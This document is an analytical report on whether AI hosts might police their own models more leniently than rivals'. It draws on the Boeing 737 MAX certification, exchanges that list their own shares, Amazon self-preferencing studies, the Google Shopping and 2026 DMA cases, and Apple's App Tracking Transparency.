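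Credit ratings resemble AI safety evaluations more closely than pollution readings do, because a rating is a judgment about future risk that nobody can check when it is issued. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang (2011) of one agency's ratings of complex debt securities, which found that the agency's internal surveillance team made more accurate judgments than its more business-oriented ratings team. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. A host might also get more accurate judgments by keeping its safety reviewers apart from the people who sell its models, though the reviewers would still work for the same company.

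### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that aircraft are safe, but it lets Boeing employees do much of the work. During certification of the 737 MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 employees doing this work, and the FAA office that oversaw them had roughly 45 staff, about half of them engineers. Boeing's share of the certification tasks rose from 28 of 87 in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

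The plane had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down automatically. MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The committee staff found several occasions when Boeing's representatives knew about a concern and apparently didn't tell the FAA. In 2013, one representative agreed to a plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have meant more certification work and pilot training. Four knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, a result the pilot considered "catastrophic". The staff found no evidence that any of the four had told the FAA.

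Not all of this conduct broke FAA rules. Gujarat's auditors reported false numbers, whereas Boeing's representatives mostly kept quiet about what they knew. A host's safety team could likewise be lenient by leaving a worrying result out of an otherwise accurate report.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The way they communicated with the FAA may have made this worse. Under an earlier system, a manufacturer's engineers who represented the FAA dealt regularly with an FAA contact. Under the system that applied to the MAX, Boeing appointed the representatives, and they communicated with the FAA's experts through Boeing managers. A host's reviewers usually have no regulator to report to, so they may have even less protection from such pressure.

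However, the conflict of interest was only part of what went wrong. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The FAA's guidance did not adequately cover adding new technology to existing aircraft models, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The committee staff also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing, so moving the work to a public agency would not necessarily have removed the company's influence. Both investigations came after two crashes, and neither can show how many faults Boeing's representatives caught.

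The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the certificates that clear individual planes for delivery, starting with the 737 MAX in 2019 and then the 787 in 2022. A later arrangement allowed a more direct comparison. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors took weekly turns at these final checks, which the FAA expected would free its own inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. In July 2026, the FAA concluded that both groups were producing similar findings and let Boeing resume certifying planes, as Funk (2026) reported in *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying its planes are airworthy*.

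This is evidence that a company's own inspectors can match a regulator's. But Boeing's inspectors knew the FAA was watching them, and checking a finished plane against an approved design is easier than judging a new one. The FAA stayed more closely involved in design. When it approved the 737 MAX-7 in August 2026, it said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other safety-critical areas (FAA, 2026).

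Boeing's representatives assess their own employer's product, as a host's safety reviewers do, and this is the most important similarity between them. But Boeing does not certify Airbus planes, so we can't tell from this case whether a company applies a stricter standard to its competitors.

### Exchanges that list their own shares

Stock exchanges come closer to a host's position because they supervise other companies alongside themselves. An exchange sets rules for the companies listed on it, such as when they must publish important news, and can suspend trading in their shares. Many exchanges once belonged to their members but are now companies with outside shareholders. The Australian exchange listed its shares on its own market in 1998, and the Hong Kong and Singapore exchanges did the same in 2000. Each would then have had to decide whether to suspend trading in its own shares. An exchange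 may also supervise companies that compete with it.

Under Australia's Corporations Act, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, a public regulator, decides whether to admit, suspend or remove a stock exchange's own shares. The exchange continues to supervise the other listed companies. In Hong Kong, the Securities and Futures Commission supervises the exchange's parent as a listed company. It can also take over a case about another company if the exchange has a conflict of interest, which matters most when that company is a competitor.

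The New York Stock Exchange, which lists its parent company's shares, does more of the oversight itself. Its regulatory staff monitor the parent's compliance, report regularly to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and have an outside accounting firm review that compliance each year.

These rules show that lawmakers and regulators took the conflict seriously, but they are not evidence that exchanges had been lenient with themselves. They also do not allow a comparison like the one in Gujarat, because regulators took over the self-listed company's case without first measuring how the exchange would have handled it.

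The remedy could still suit AI hosts. A public body could decide whether Microsoft's MAI models met the catalogue's safety rules, while Microsoft continued to review most of the thousands of other models. But if the public body took only the MAI cases, Microsoft could still be too strict with Anthropic or OpenAI. Letting the public body take over a competitor's case, as Hong Kong's regulator can, would address that problem.

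Judging AI models would be harder for a public body than supervising a listed exchange. Financial regulators already know how to judge late accounts and misleading announcements, but this body would need its own testers and access to the models. It would also need Microsoft's records of how the company had treated rival models, because without them it could not hold MAI to the same standard.

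## Statistical studies of own-product bias in online stores

Amazon's online store sells batteries, bin bags and T-shirts under its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, alongside rival products, and Amazon decides the order in which shoppers see them. Amazon ranks its own products constantly and anyone can see the results, whereas an exchange rarely has to decide whether to suspend its own shares. The order matters because shoppers usually stop at the first page of results. In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) tracked real searches and found that shoppers did so 72% of the time.

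Amazon's brands tend to rank above other brands in its search results. For *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny*, Waldfogel (2024) ran 100 common searches every week on 22 of Amazon's national sites from June 2023 to March 2024. The median Amazon-brand product appeared in position 31, and the median product from other brands appeared in position 76.

That gap does not prove bias, because a neutral store would also put cheap products with many ratings near the top. In the searches Farronato and colleagues recorded that returned at least one Amazon brand, Amazon's products cost $26 on average and had about 20,000 customer ratings, compared with $38 and about 7,600 ratings for the other products. To test for bias, researchers have to work out where Amazon's products would have ranked if another company had owned them.

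Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, describe a store that gives each product a score and ranks products by it:

score = κ₁ × log(price) + κ₂ × appeal + ψ × (1 if the store owns the product, 0 if not)

Appeal is how attractive a product is to shoppers at its price, regardless of its position on the page. A store can legitimately choose the weights κ₁ and κ₂, which balance sellers' revenue against shoppers' benefit. The bias is ψ, a bonus for the store's own products that benefits neither shoppers nor sellers as a group. Nobody outside the store can observe appeal directly, and the methods differ mainly in what they use in its place.

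### Comparing products with the same visible traits

The most common method uses traits that a researcher can observe, such as price, star rating and delivery speed, as a proxy for a product's appeal to shoppers. The researcher then checks whether the store's own products rank higher than others with the same traits. Any gap measures bias only if those traits cover everything that could justify a better rank.

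In 2022, Farronato and colleagues recruited 184 frequent Amazon shoppers in the United States, who installed a browser extension that recorded 228,281 results from 3,019 searches. Within the same search, Amazon's brands ranked about 6.2 places higher than other products. The advantage fell to 3.8 places after the researchers adjusted for price, ratings, delivery and how well the product's title matched the search. Sponsored products, which sellers had paid to promote, ranked about 6.6 places higher. Across several versions of the analysis, the advantage for Amazon's brands was 30% to 60% as large as the advantage for sponsored products.

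Shoppers' trust in familiar names probably does not explain Amazon's advantage on its own. The researchers flagged 86 well-known brands, including Duracell and Pampers, and found that they ranked less than one place higher than similar products, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. But the researchers could not see how often shoppers clicked on or bought each product, and they accept that those figures might justify the ranking.

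The adjustments can also hide bias. Amazon's brands may have so many ratings partly because Amazon displayed them prominently in the past. A researcher who adjusts for ratings would then count the result of earlier favouritism as merit.

*Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (Jürgensmeier and Skiera, 2024) found almost no favouritism. Several sellers often offer an identical item on Amazon, and Amazon picks one as the default seller, who then makes most of the sales. The first study followed the same product as its default seller changed, to control for differences in quality between products that the researchers couldn't observe. If Amazon favours itself in search, a product should become easier to find on days when Amazon is the default seller.

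One study followed 2,276 products on Amazon's German, French and British sites for 242 days in 2020 and 2021. It measured a product's visibility by multiplying each search term's popularity by the chance that a shopper clicks on a result in the product's position, then adding up the results over a million search terms. When Amazon was the default seller, best-selling products were 11% more visible in Germany, 22% in France and 39% in Britain.

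Almost all of that difference disappeared once the researchers compared each product with itself and adjusted for price, sales, delivery and ratings. Only one of their eight samples, French best-sellers, still had a statistically significant advantage (4.9%). If the eight tests were independent, at least one such result would occur about a third of the time even without any bias.

This result is more reassuring where the sample is larger. For best-sellers from all three countries combined, the estimates imply an advantage between −4% and +8%, which rules out a large bias. For batteries, the range is −11% to +73%, so a large bias remains possible.

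Their second study compared Amazon Basics products with similar house-brand products from other sellers. Amazon's were 46% to 50% less visible, the opposite of what Farronato and colleagues found. Several differences in method could explain the conflicting results. Jürgensmeier and Skiera used anonymous searches rather than personalised ones, and compared Amazon's products with close substitutes rather than everything on the page. They counted only unpaid search results, so they would have missed promotion elsewhere on the site. They also adjusted for sales, which prominent placement can increase.

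### Comparing sales at the same rank

The second method uses sales instead of a list of product traits. If a store ranks its own products higher than shoppers' tastes justify, those products should sell worse than rivals' products in the same position. The researcher does not need to know why shoppers like a product, because its sales reflect everything they care about.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose a store sells its own kettle alongside rivals' kettles, with these invented figures:

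| | Store's own kettle | Rivals' kettles |
|---|---|---|
| Price and rating | $30, 4.5 stars | $30, 4.5 stars |
| Average position | 3rd | 7th |
| Daily sales when shown 3rd | 50 | 50 |

A researcher who compares kettles with the same price and rating finds that an online store ranks its own four places higher than its rivals'. But a researcher who compares sales finds no bias, because the store's kettle sells as well in third place as rivals' kettles do in that position. The store's kettle might come with a three-year guarantee that shoppers value but the first researcher's data omit, in which case the second researcher is right.

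However, the second method works only if search position affects sales in the same way for both kinds of product and nothing else raises sales of the store's own. Suppose the store also recommends its kettle on the home page, and 20 of the 50 daily sales come from there. Search then produces only 30 sales, compared with 50 for the rivals. The store has ranked its kettle too high, but a researcher who looks only at total sales would miss this.

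Reimers and Waldfogel compared the two methods in simulated markets where they had set the true bias. The sales comparison gave the right answer in 98% of cases and the comparison of visible traits in 78%. When there was no bias, the comparison of traits was right only 13% of the time. The simulation suited the sales comparison, though, because position affected all products' sales equally and the researchers knew the sales exactly.

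They then tried both methods on Amazon's Kindle Daily Deal, a daily page of about 50 discounted ebooks, some of which Amazon publishes itself. Their data covered 76 days in 2022. Amazon's own books had an average position of 17.5, compared with 26.5 for the others, although Amazon's books sold less than half as many copies on average.

Both methods found favouritism, but their estimates of its size differed widely. Amazon's books ranked about 24% better than similar books after the researchers adjusted for price, reviews and the previous year's sales. In the sales comparison, which adjusted for price, Amazon's books sold 50% fewer copies than other books in the same position. Taken literally, the sales result would mean that any Amazon book in second place or lower should have been last on the page.

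The larger figure may be exaggerated because the researchers used sales estimates rather than Amazon's own records. Those estimates may not separate purchases from borrowing through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, which included nearly all of Amazon's books but only some of the others. Even so, Amazon's books ranked well despite selling poorly, and hidden quality does not easily explain that.

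### Looking for a sudden change

Researchers can look for sudden changes in a product's rank instead of deciding what its rank should be. The parts of a product's appeal that they can't measure usually change slowly, so if its rank drops within weeks while its price and ratings stay the same, the store has probably changed how it treats the product.

In September 2023, the EU designated Amazon as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which bans large platforms from favouring their own products in rankings. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon the same month, partly over its treatment of its own brands in search. Waldfogel found that until October, Amazon's brands ranked about 30 places higher than products with similar prices, ratings and delivery. The advantage fell to about 20 places during October and stayed there until the data ended in March 2024.

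Other common brands, such as Logitech and Philips, hardly moved, so a general update to Amazon's ranking software is an unlikely explanation. About a quarter of the change came from Amazon ranking the same products lower, and the rest came from Amazon dropping some of its products from the first three pages of results. Amazon had also stopped selling some of its brands that year, but Waldfogel found the same pattern among products that were still on sale. The share of these products that appeared in the results in a given week fell from nearly 55% to about 45%.

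It is harder to say which authority caused the change. *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* (Waldfogel, 2024), an earlier version of the study, compared EU countries, where the new law applies, with countries outside the EU and found that the advantage fell by almost the same amount in both. Amazon may have applied a European change worldwide, or it may have been responding to the American lawsuit.

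The earlier version also compared Amazon with 142 other brands. Amazon had the largest ranking advantage before the change, and a larger one than about 98% of the other brands afterwards. Before the change, its advantage was also about eight places larger in EU countries than elsewhere. Location therefore probably does not explain why Jürgensmeier and Skiera found no favouritism in Germany and France, though their data were about three years older.

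This is good evidence that Amazon changed how it treated its own brands, but not that the old ranking was unfair. Amazon stated in March 2024 that its rankings were unbiased. If they were unbiased by then, and its products had not become less appealing, Amazon had been favouring them before October. But the old ranking may also have been fair, and Amazon may have pushed its products down to satisfy regulators. An AI host under investigation might similarly become stricter with its own model than the model's risks justify.

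### Whether shoppers want the house brand

ITIF's comparison of self-preferencing to a shop displaying its own brand is somewhat persuasive. House brands make up almost 20% of the products that physical shops sell, but only 2.5% of the Amazon purchases made by a sample of frequent customers. Reimers and Waldfogel respond to such comparisons that a large platform with little competition risks less by annoying its customers. They also treat whether bias exists and whether it should be banned as separate questions.

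*Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025) examined the second question with an experiment in which 1,579 Americans completed shopping tasks in 2023 using a browser extension. The extension hid Amazon's brands from one randomly chosen group. For another group, it hid the same number of products at random, so that the researchers could separate the effect of losing Amazon's brands from the effect of having fewer choices. Shoppers who could not see Amazon's brands chose products with similar prices and star ratings but fewer reviews. They did not search for longer or visit other stores more often.

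Farronato and colleagues then used these choices to model how much shoppers valued each product. They estimate that removing Amazon's brands would reduce the benefit shoppers got from shopping in those categories by about 5.5%. In the model, moving the brands down the results, to the positions their visible traits or average appeal would justify, did not help shoppers either. Many shoppers had no special liking for Amazon's brands, but a substantial group preferred them and gained from finding them quickly.

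So a store can give its products more prominence than their visible traits justify without making shoppers worse off. But the experiment covered only a few months, and the model did not account for the possibility that rivals might stop improving their products or leave the store. One of the researchers, Fradkin, was working for Amazon by August 2025, after the research was complete.

The result does not extend to safety rules, because an AI model can harm people who never chose it.

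### A causal definition of neutral ranking

These studies use different tests partly because the law does not define which products count as similar. The DMA bars a gatekeeper from ranking its own products more favourably than "similar" ones from other companies. Haupt's *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision* (January 2026) proposes a definition borrowed from research on discrimination by algorithms. Under that definition, ownership may affect a product's rank only by changing an accurate prediction of what shoppers will do.

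The store first predicts how likely shoppers are to click on or buy the product in each possible position. These predictions must be calibrated, which means that they match the average result the store would get if it actually put the product there. The ranking is neutral if, among products with the same predictions and the same competition, ownership makes no further difference to rank. In symbols:

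A ⊥ R | Y′, C

Here A is ownership, R is rank, Y′ is the set of predictions and C is the competing offers. The formula means that A and R are independent once Y′ and C are known.

Suppose 4% of shoppers would buy a kettle listed third under an unknown name, and 5% would buy it under the store's name. The store may rank its own kettle as a 5% product because the name attracts buyers, but earning a higher margin on the kettle does not justify ranking it as a 6% product.

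Stores could evade a simpler rule that banned only the use of ownership itself. For example, they could rank products higher for shipping from the store's warehouses, and most of those products might be the store's own. Under Haupt's proposal, a trait that closely tracks ownership can affect rank only by helping to predict purchases.

Calibrated predictions require experiments, because a store's ordinary records mix a product's appeal with the effect of its position. Haupt suggests showing results in random order for a tiny share of traffic, such as 0.01%. This is practical, since the travel site Expedia released data from 2013 in which it had shuffled the hotels in 121,545 of 399,342 searches.

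The definition is based on what customers choose, which is a weakness when applied to AI because some customers would choose a model for refusing fewer dangerous requests. A catalogue could rank such a model first and still be neutral under this definition. A definition of neutral policing would therefore have to use predicted harm instead of predicted purchases, so that a host could treat its own model more leniently only if that model was likely to do less harm.

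### Applying these methods to safety rules

Outsiders can copy a page of search results, but they usually cannot see how sensitive a filter is or learn that a host considered suspending a model and decided not to. Most of these methods would therefore need the host's own records. The DMA's ban covers ranking and the related indexing and crawling of products, not filter settings or suspension decisions.

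Comparing models with the same visible traits is the easiest method for an outsider to try. A tester can send identical harmful requests to the host's own model and a rival's through the same cloud service. But the models may differ in ways that the requests do not reveal, as the kettles did.

For a filter, comparing the harm that gets through would be the equivalent of comparing sales. A host already has the answers its filter blocked, so reviewers could grade a random sample of blocked and delivered answers from each model without putting users at risk. The grades would show what share of each model's harmful answers the filter catches, which block rates alone cannot show.

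Suspensions are harder to compare because nobody sees the harm a suspended model would have done. Comparing the models that remain on sale can also mislead. Suppose a host removes every model it expects to give more than 5 harmful answers per 1,000. Its own two models give 4 each, and two rival models give 1 and 3. The host's models give twice as many harmful answers on average, even though the host applied the same limit to all four. A researcher would have to compare models close to the limit, using the host's own risk estimates.

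The random trials that Haupt recommends for rankings would rarely be acceptable for penalties. Ranking a kettle too high or too low for a few shoppers does almost no harm, but a host can't suspend customers at random or leave a dangerous model running for an experiment.

A sudden change may be easier to study. If a host launches its first model, researchers could check whether the host soon becomes stricter with competing models, provided they started collecting data before the launch. Waldfogel could measure Amazon's change in October 2023 because the weekly searches had begun in June.

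Another limitation is that there may be too few cases. Waldfogel had more than eight million search listings, while a host may have only a handful of its own models and may hardly ever suspend one. Filters make millions of decisions, which could support a statistical test, but suspensions are probably too rare, so a regulator would have to read the file on each suspension.

Some of the necessary data may become available in Europe. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines, and Reimers and Waldfogel suggest using this access to test for biased rankings. The Act is more likely to help researchers study social networks such as X and Facebook than cloud catalogues of AI models, which are a different kind of service.

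## Competition cases on search and Google's own services

Competition authorities can demand internal records that outside researchers lack. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, used that power in the Google Shopping case and documented a quality rule that Google applied to rival websites but not to its own service. The case concerns shopping results, not dangerous products, but anyone accusing an AI host of leniency would have to prove a similar difference between how it treats its own models and those of its rivals.

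### A quality rule with one exemption

Comparison shopping services show what many online shops charge for the same product. They sell nothing themselves and rely heavily on search engines for visitors. Google launched its own service, Froogle, in Europe in 2004, when several competitors were already established. It did badly, and an internal Google document from 2006 contained the line "Froogle simply doesn't work", according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017). Google later renamed Froogle Google Product Search and then Google Shopping.

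The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court* (2021) describes how Google ranked rival services, which appeared in its ordinary search results as plain blue links. Google adjusted the order of those links with algorithms that demote pages with certain traits. One of them, Panda, tended to demote comparison sites because they had little original content. The demotion algorithms had affected the great majority of the 361 competing comparison services on a list Google gave the Commission.

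Google never applied these algorithms to its own service. From 2008, it showed the service's results in a box at or near the top of the page, with pictures and prices that rivals' links could not include. The Commission found that Google's service shared many of the traits for which the algorithms demoted its competitors. The algorithms would probably have demoted it too if Google had treated it as an ordinary website.

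The Commission objected that Google did not hold its own service to the same standards of position and display as its rivals, as summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google and Alphabet v Commission (Google Shopping)* (2024). It did not object to the quality rule itself, and a search engine may be right to demote pages that mostly repeat other people's text. Google was lenient because it penalised only its rivals under this rule, although its own service had the same faults.

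### The evidence on traffic

The Commission analysed about 1.7 billion search queries. Even the best-placed rival appeared, on average, on the fourth page of results. Few users look that far. The ten results on the first page receive about 95% of all clicks on ordinary results, and the first result on page two receives about 1%. A result's quality and its position each affect how many clicks it gets. When the top result moved to third place, it lost about half its clicks.

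Traffic to Google's service grew 45-fold in the United Kingdom, 35-fold in Germany and 19-fold in France after the conduct began in each country. The Commission also found that some rival sites suddenly lost most of their traffic. The losses were 80% in France, 85% in Britain and as much as 92% in Germany.

The growth looks so large partly because Google's service started out unpopular, and the falls are for particular websites, not an average across all rivals. Panda would have hurt rival comparison sites even if Google had applied it to its own service too. The evidence of favouritism is therefore that Google exempted its own service, while the drop in rivals' visibility shows how severe the penalty was.

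In *The European Commission decision on online shopping*, Google also attributed its rivals' decline to shoppers moving to Amazon. That could explain a gradual decline more easily than a sudden one. In the five countries where the Commission tracked visibility from 2010 to 2016, rivals' visibility fell sharply after Google launched Panda and never recovered.

In June 2017, the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion and ordered it to position and display rival services using the same processes and methods it used for its own.

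### Whether Google meant to harm its rivals

The Commission did not rely on any intention to harm competitors. Project DISCO, a blog critical of the decision, stresses that there was no evidence that Google deliberately picked out individual competitors to demote. Google had adopted general criteria that happened to demote comparison sites.

American investigators described more deliberate conduct from an earlier period. MarTech's *FTC Report* quotes a US Federal Trade Commission staff report on changes Google made in 2006 and 2007. According to the staff report, Google at first drew up a list of comparison shopping sites and demoted them. Google said it wanted more varied results, and MarTech's writer guessed that the company thought links to actual shops would serve people better.

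The people Google hired to rate its search results disliked the change. An opinion piece in the NZ Herald by a critic of Google claims that the company then reworked the algorithm at least four times, and altered its rating criteria, before the feedback became "slightly positive". This is the critic's interpretation of a staff report, which records what investigators believed rather than what a court found. If this account is right, Google changed the test until its preferred rule passed. An AI host that designs its own safety evaluation could do the same.

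### Google's defences in court

Google argued before the General Court that it treated ordinary results and product boxes differently because they were different kinds of result. It built ordinary results from pages its software had collected across the web, and product boxes from data that shops sent it directly. The court held that the treatment depended on whose results they were rather than their type. A rival's result could never have the same position or pictures as Google's, however useful it was to the shopper.

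AI hosts also sort models into categories with different rules, as Microsoft does with the models it sells directly and those of its partners. The court's reasoning suggests checking whether a rival's model can qualify for the same category as the host's own. Some can on Azure, including selected DeepSeek models, whereas comparison services could get into a later version of Google's box only by becoming shops themselves.

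Google also defended its boxes by saying it showed them only when they were more relevant than the links below. The court considered this beside the point because a rival could be more relevant and still not get a box. It also doubted the claim, since Google had said elsewhere in the case that it couldn't compare its product results directly with those of its rivals because it did not have their data or know how they ranked products.

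Google also argued that the boxes were rare, appearing for 23% of product searches and at the top of the page for only 4%. The court replied that those figures meant little without knowing how often rivals, which were prone to demotion, reached a comparable position. Similarly, a host's defence that it seldom bends a rule for its own model would mean little unless we knew how often it did so for rivals' models.

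Finally, Google said that equal treatment was technically impossible. The court held that a company must demonstrate such a justification, particularly when it knows the facts better than the regulator. This matters for AI because the host usually has the only complete records. If courts took the same approach to safety, a host that put a looser filter on its own model would have to explain why, and the regulator would not have to rule out every innocent reason first.

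The court upheld the fine but rejected part of the case, finding no proof that the conduct had even potential effects on competition among general search engines, as opposed to comparison services.

Google appealed again and lost in September 2024. *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024) explains that a dominant company does not automatically break the law by favouring its own products. The Court found Google's conduct unlawful because of the characteristics of the market and the specific circumstances of the case.

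The dispute has continued since the ruling, with comparison services seeking damages in the United Kingdom, as the Competition Appeal Tribunal (2025) noted in a preliminary judgment. A Stockholm court has ruled for Klarna Technologies in a similar claim. PPC Land, a trade publication about search advertising, put Google's loss in that case at £950 million and reported that the court found the abuse had never stopped.

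### The July 2026 decision under the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act lets the Commission reach the same kind of finding in fewer steps. Under Article 6(5), a gatekeeper must not treat its own services and products "more favourably, in ranking and related indexing and crawling" than similar ones from other companies. Search engines collect web pages by crawling and store them by indexing. The gatekeeper must also rank services on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions.

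On 23 July 2026, the European Commission found that Google had been breaking this rule since 7 March 2024, when the rule began to apply to the company. The Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) lists Google's services for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, local places, maps, translation, sports results and games.

According to PPC Land's account of the 153-page decision, the Commission had to establish for each service that Google offered something distinct from search and displayed it with the search results, that other companies offered similar services that also appeared there, and that Google treated its own service more favourably.

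Solitaire is the simplest example. When someone searches for "play solitaire", Google shows a playable game on the results page. Google wrote the game itself instead of finding it on the web, so the Commission did not regard it as a search result. The Commission applied similar reasoning to sports scores, because Google took them mainly from a chosen group of data suppliers.

To decide whether Google treated its own services more favourably, the Commission interpreted prominence broadly, considering how often Google displayed a service, how much information it showed, whether it added pictures, and what people could do without leaving the page. Google's shopping results, for example, had a preview page with prices, ratings and delivery costs. They also had a Products tab at the top of the page, while no individual rival had a tab. Buttons for directions opened Google Maps, but competing hotel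 and local services had no comparable link to their own maps.

Some rivals could gain more prominence by becoming Google's business partners. The Commission held that requiring them to do so without justification was not equal treatment, because it turned competitors into suppliers of Google's own service.

Google contested the law more than the facts:

| Google's argument | The Commission's answer |
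|---|---|
| Search results can take any form, including direct answers | They can, but a feature that lets people compare offers or play a game does more than search |
| Services are similar only if people use them as alternatives | Services are similar if they perform the same tasks |
| Only evidence about users can show that a feature is a separate service | What the feature does is enough |
| There is no evidence of harm to rivals, suppliers or users | The DMA does not require any |

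In Google Shopping, the Commission had to show that the conduct could harm competition, which is why it collected so much traffic data. The 2026 decision establishes that Google treated its own services better, but not that anyone was worse off. This makes the decision easier to defend legally but less informative about the effects of Google's conduct.

The later findings are also weaker evidence about policing. In the earlier case, Google penalised rivals for a fault that it overlooked in its own service. The later findings, as PPC Land reports them, are mostly about extra prominence, which favours Google's services but doesn't excuse them from a rule.

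### The fine and the appeals

The €890 million penalty often given in news reports combines two decisions. The European Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search and €430 million for restricting how app developers on Google Play could direct customers to offers elsewhere, according to its *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). These were Google's first penalties under the Digital Markets Act and followed fines for Apple and Meta the year before, according to Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026).

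The search fine was about 0.13% of the annual worldwide turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Commission could have fined it up to 10%, or roughly €35.6 billion, but took into account that this was one of its first decisions under the DMA. Google had argued for no fine because the case covered new legal ground and the law was unclear, as Crofts reported in *Google failed in pursuit of fine reduction in EU self-preferencing sanction* (2026). The Commission replied that Google "could not have been unaware" that it was breaking the rule.

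Google had 60 days to comply. The Commission said that the company had already started testing changes to its shopping, hotel and flight results, and called them substantial progress. The decision records no change to Google's compliance measures since March 2024. The two statements can both be true, because tests do not alter what Google did during the breach.

Fortune (2026) reported that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said the DMA forces the company to remove features that Europeans like, such as instant prices. This concern is reasonable because Google can comply either by giving rivals the same prominence as its own services or by making its own services less prominent, and in the second case people may lose something useful.

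Google was considering an appeal when the Commission announced the fines, but the appeal it made public in September 2026 concerns separate orders from 16 July. *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) sets out these orders, which require Google to share search data with competitors and to give rival AI services the same access to Android phones as its own Gemini. Google objects that the orders would expose people's search histories and weaken "vital security protections on Android", in a statement quoted by Schwartz (2026) in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*. Google is using safety as an argument against equal treatment, and it may be right about the risk even though it also gains from keeping competitors out.

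### Whether Article 6(5) covers filters and suspensions

Article 6(5) would apply if a gatekeeper ranked AI products lower for failing a safety test but exempted its own, because it would be treating its own product more favourably in ranking, much as Google did with Panda. The ban extends to indexing, so a gatekeeper could also be in breach if it kept rivals' unsafe pages out of its search index but left its own in.

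Using a filter to block a chatbot's answer, or suspending a customer for misuse, does not change any ranking. Neither action therefore fits the wording, although both can harm a rival far more than losing a few places would.

Removing a rival's model from sale is harder to classify because the Commission's test compares services that both appear in the results, and a removed model doesn't appear at all. One could still argue that a model nobody can find has the worst possible rank.

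The ban also applies only to services the Commission has designated. Google's 2023 designation covers Search, Maps, Shopping, Play, YouTube, Android, Chrome and its advertising services, but not its cloud business, where it sells AI models. The Commission has dealt with cloud services in separate DMA proceedings.

The older law that the Commission used in Google Shopping is broader in that it prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position by any means, so a discriminatory filter or suspension could qualify. But dominance would be harder to prove. Google had more than 90% of the search market in most of the countries concerned, while a business that wants Claude can buy it from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

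Even where an equal-treatment rule applied, it might not make anyone safer. In an earlier example, a host's filter caught 80% of the harmful answers from a rival's model but only about 27% of those from its own. The host could comply by catching only 27% of both. In shopping results, whether Google ranks its rivals higher or its own service lower makes little difference to safety, but a rule for filters would also need a minimum standard.

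### AI-written answers in search

Google now uses AI to answer some searches itself. AI Overviews are summaries within the search results, and AI Mode answers questions in a conversation. The July decision did not cover either feature. The Commission noted that Google had proposed ways of applying the decision's principles to both, and said talks would continue.

It isn't clear that Article 6(5) treats an AI Overview as a separate service. A summary based on web pages looks more like a search result than solitaire does, but a feature that holds a conversation does more than find pages. In a surgeon's lawsuit over an AI Overview, a Frankfurt court read the idea of a separate product narrowly, PPC Land reports, while acknowledging that the question remains open. The court dismissed the suit but confirmed that Google can be liable for false information in these summaries.

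Turkey's competition authority has gone beyond talks, opening a preliminary inquiry in August 2026 and then a formal investigation into both features, according to Antitrust Intelligence's *Turkish Regulatory Pressure Mounts Over Google's AI Features* (2026). The authority is examining whether AI answers take visitors away from news sites, whether Google's contracts with publishers are unfair, and whether the features shut out competing chatbots. It is also examining whether Google discriminates in how it selects and licenses news content.

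In October, the authority imposed temporary measures, pending a final decision, that require Google to offer publishers fair terms and let them keep their content out of AI features without losing their place in ordinary search. It acted on what it considered strong initial signs of a breach, but it has not yet ruled that one occurred.

A complaint modeled on Google Shopping would be that Google excuses its AI answers from the quality rules it applies to other websites, which is not quite the same as any of those concerns. The comparison has some basis, because Panda demoted sites that had little original content, and an AI Overview restates what other sites have published. Google could reply that a summary is part of the results page, not a website competing for a place on it. The General Court rejected a similar distinction in 2021, but only after finding that the rival services did the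 same job as Google's and could never receive the same treatment.

A regulator could test the complaint directly by publishing the text of several hundred AI Overviews on a new, ordinary website and human-written summaries of the same pages on another, then comparing how Google ranked the two sites. If Google's quality algorithms demoted the first site, they would be penalising text that Google displays prominently. A low rank for both would be weaker evidence, since Google might distrust new websites. The regulator could then ask Google for the ranking records to find out which rule had applied.

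## App store privacy and safety rules for rivals and for the owner

Apple decides which apps may appear in its App Store, and it also sells advertising there. In April 2021, it introduced App Tracking Transparency (ATT), which makes other companies' apps ask users' permission before tracking them across apps and websites for advertising. ATT resembles an AI host's safety rules more closely than Google's search rankings do, because its stated purpose is to protect users, and Apple wrote it, enforces it and competes with the companies it restricts.

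### What a rival app must show

Suppose a newspaper wants its iPhone app to choose adverts based on what a reader does in other apps. It needs Apple's advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. Apple releases the code only if the reader agrees in a pop-up window. There, Apple asks whether to let the app "track your activity across other companies' apps and websites". The newspaper can add a short explanation but can't change Apple's wording.

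If the reader refuses, the newspaper is not allowed to identify the phone by other means, such as its technical settings or a scrambled version of the reader's email address. Apple's reviewers can suspend or ban an app that breaks these rules. Apple had enforced its privacy rules this way in 2018, when it temporarily barred several French news apps, including Le Figaro's, saying they passed on users' locations without consent.

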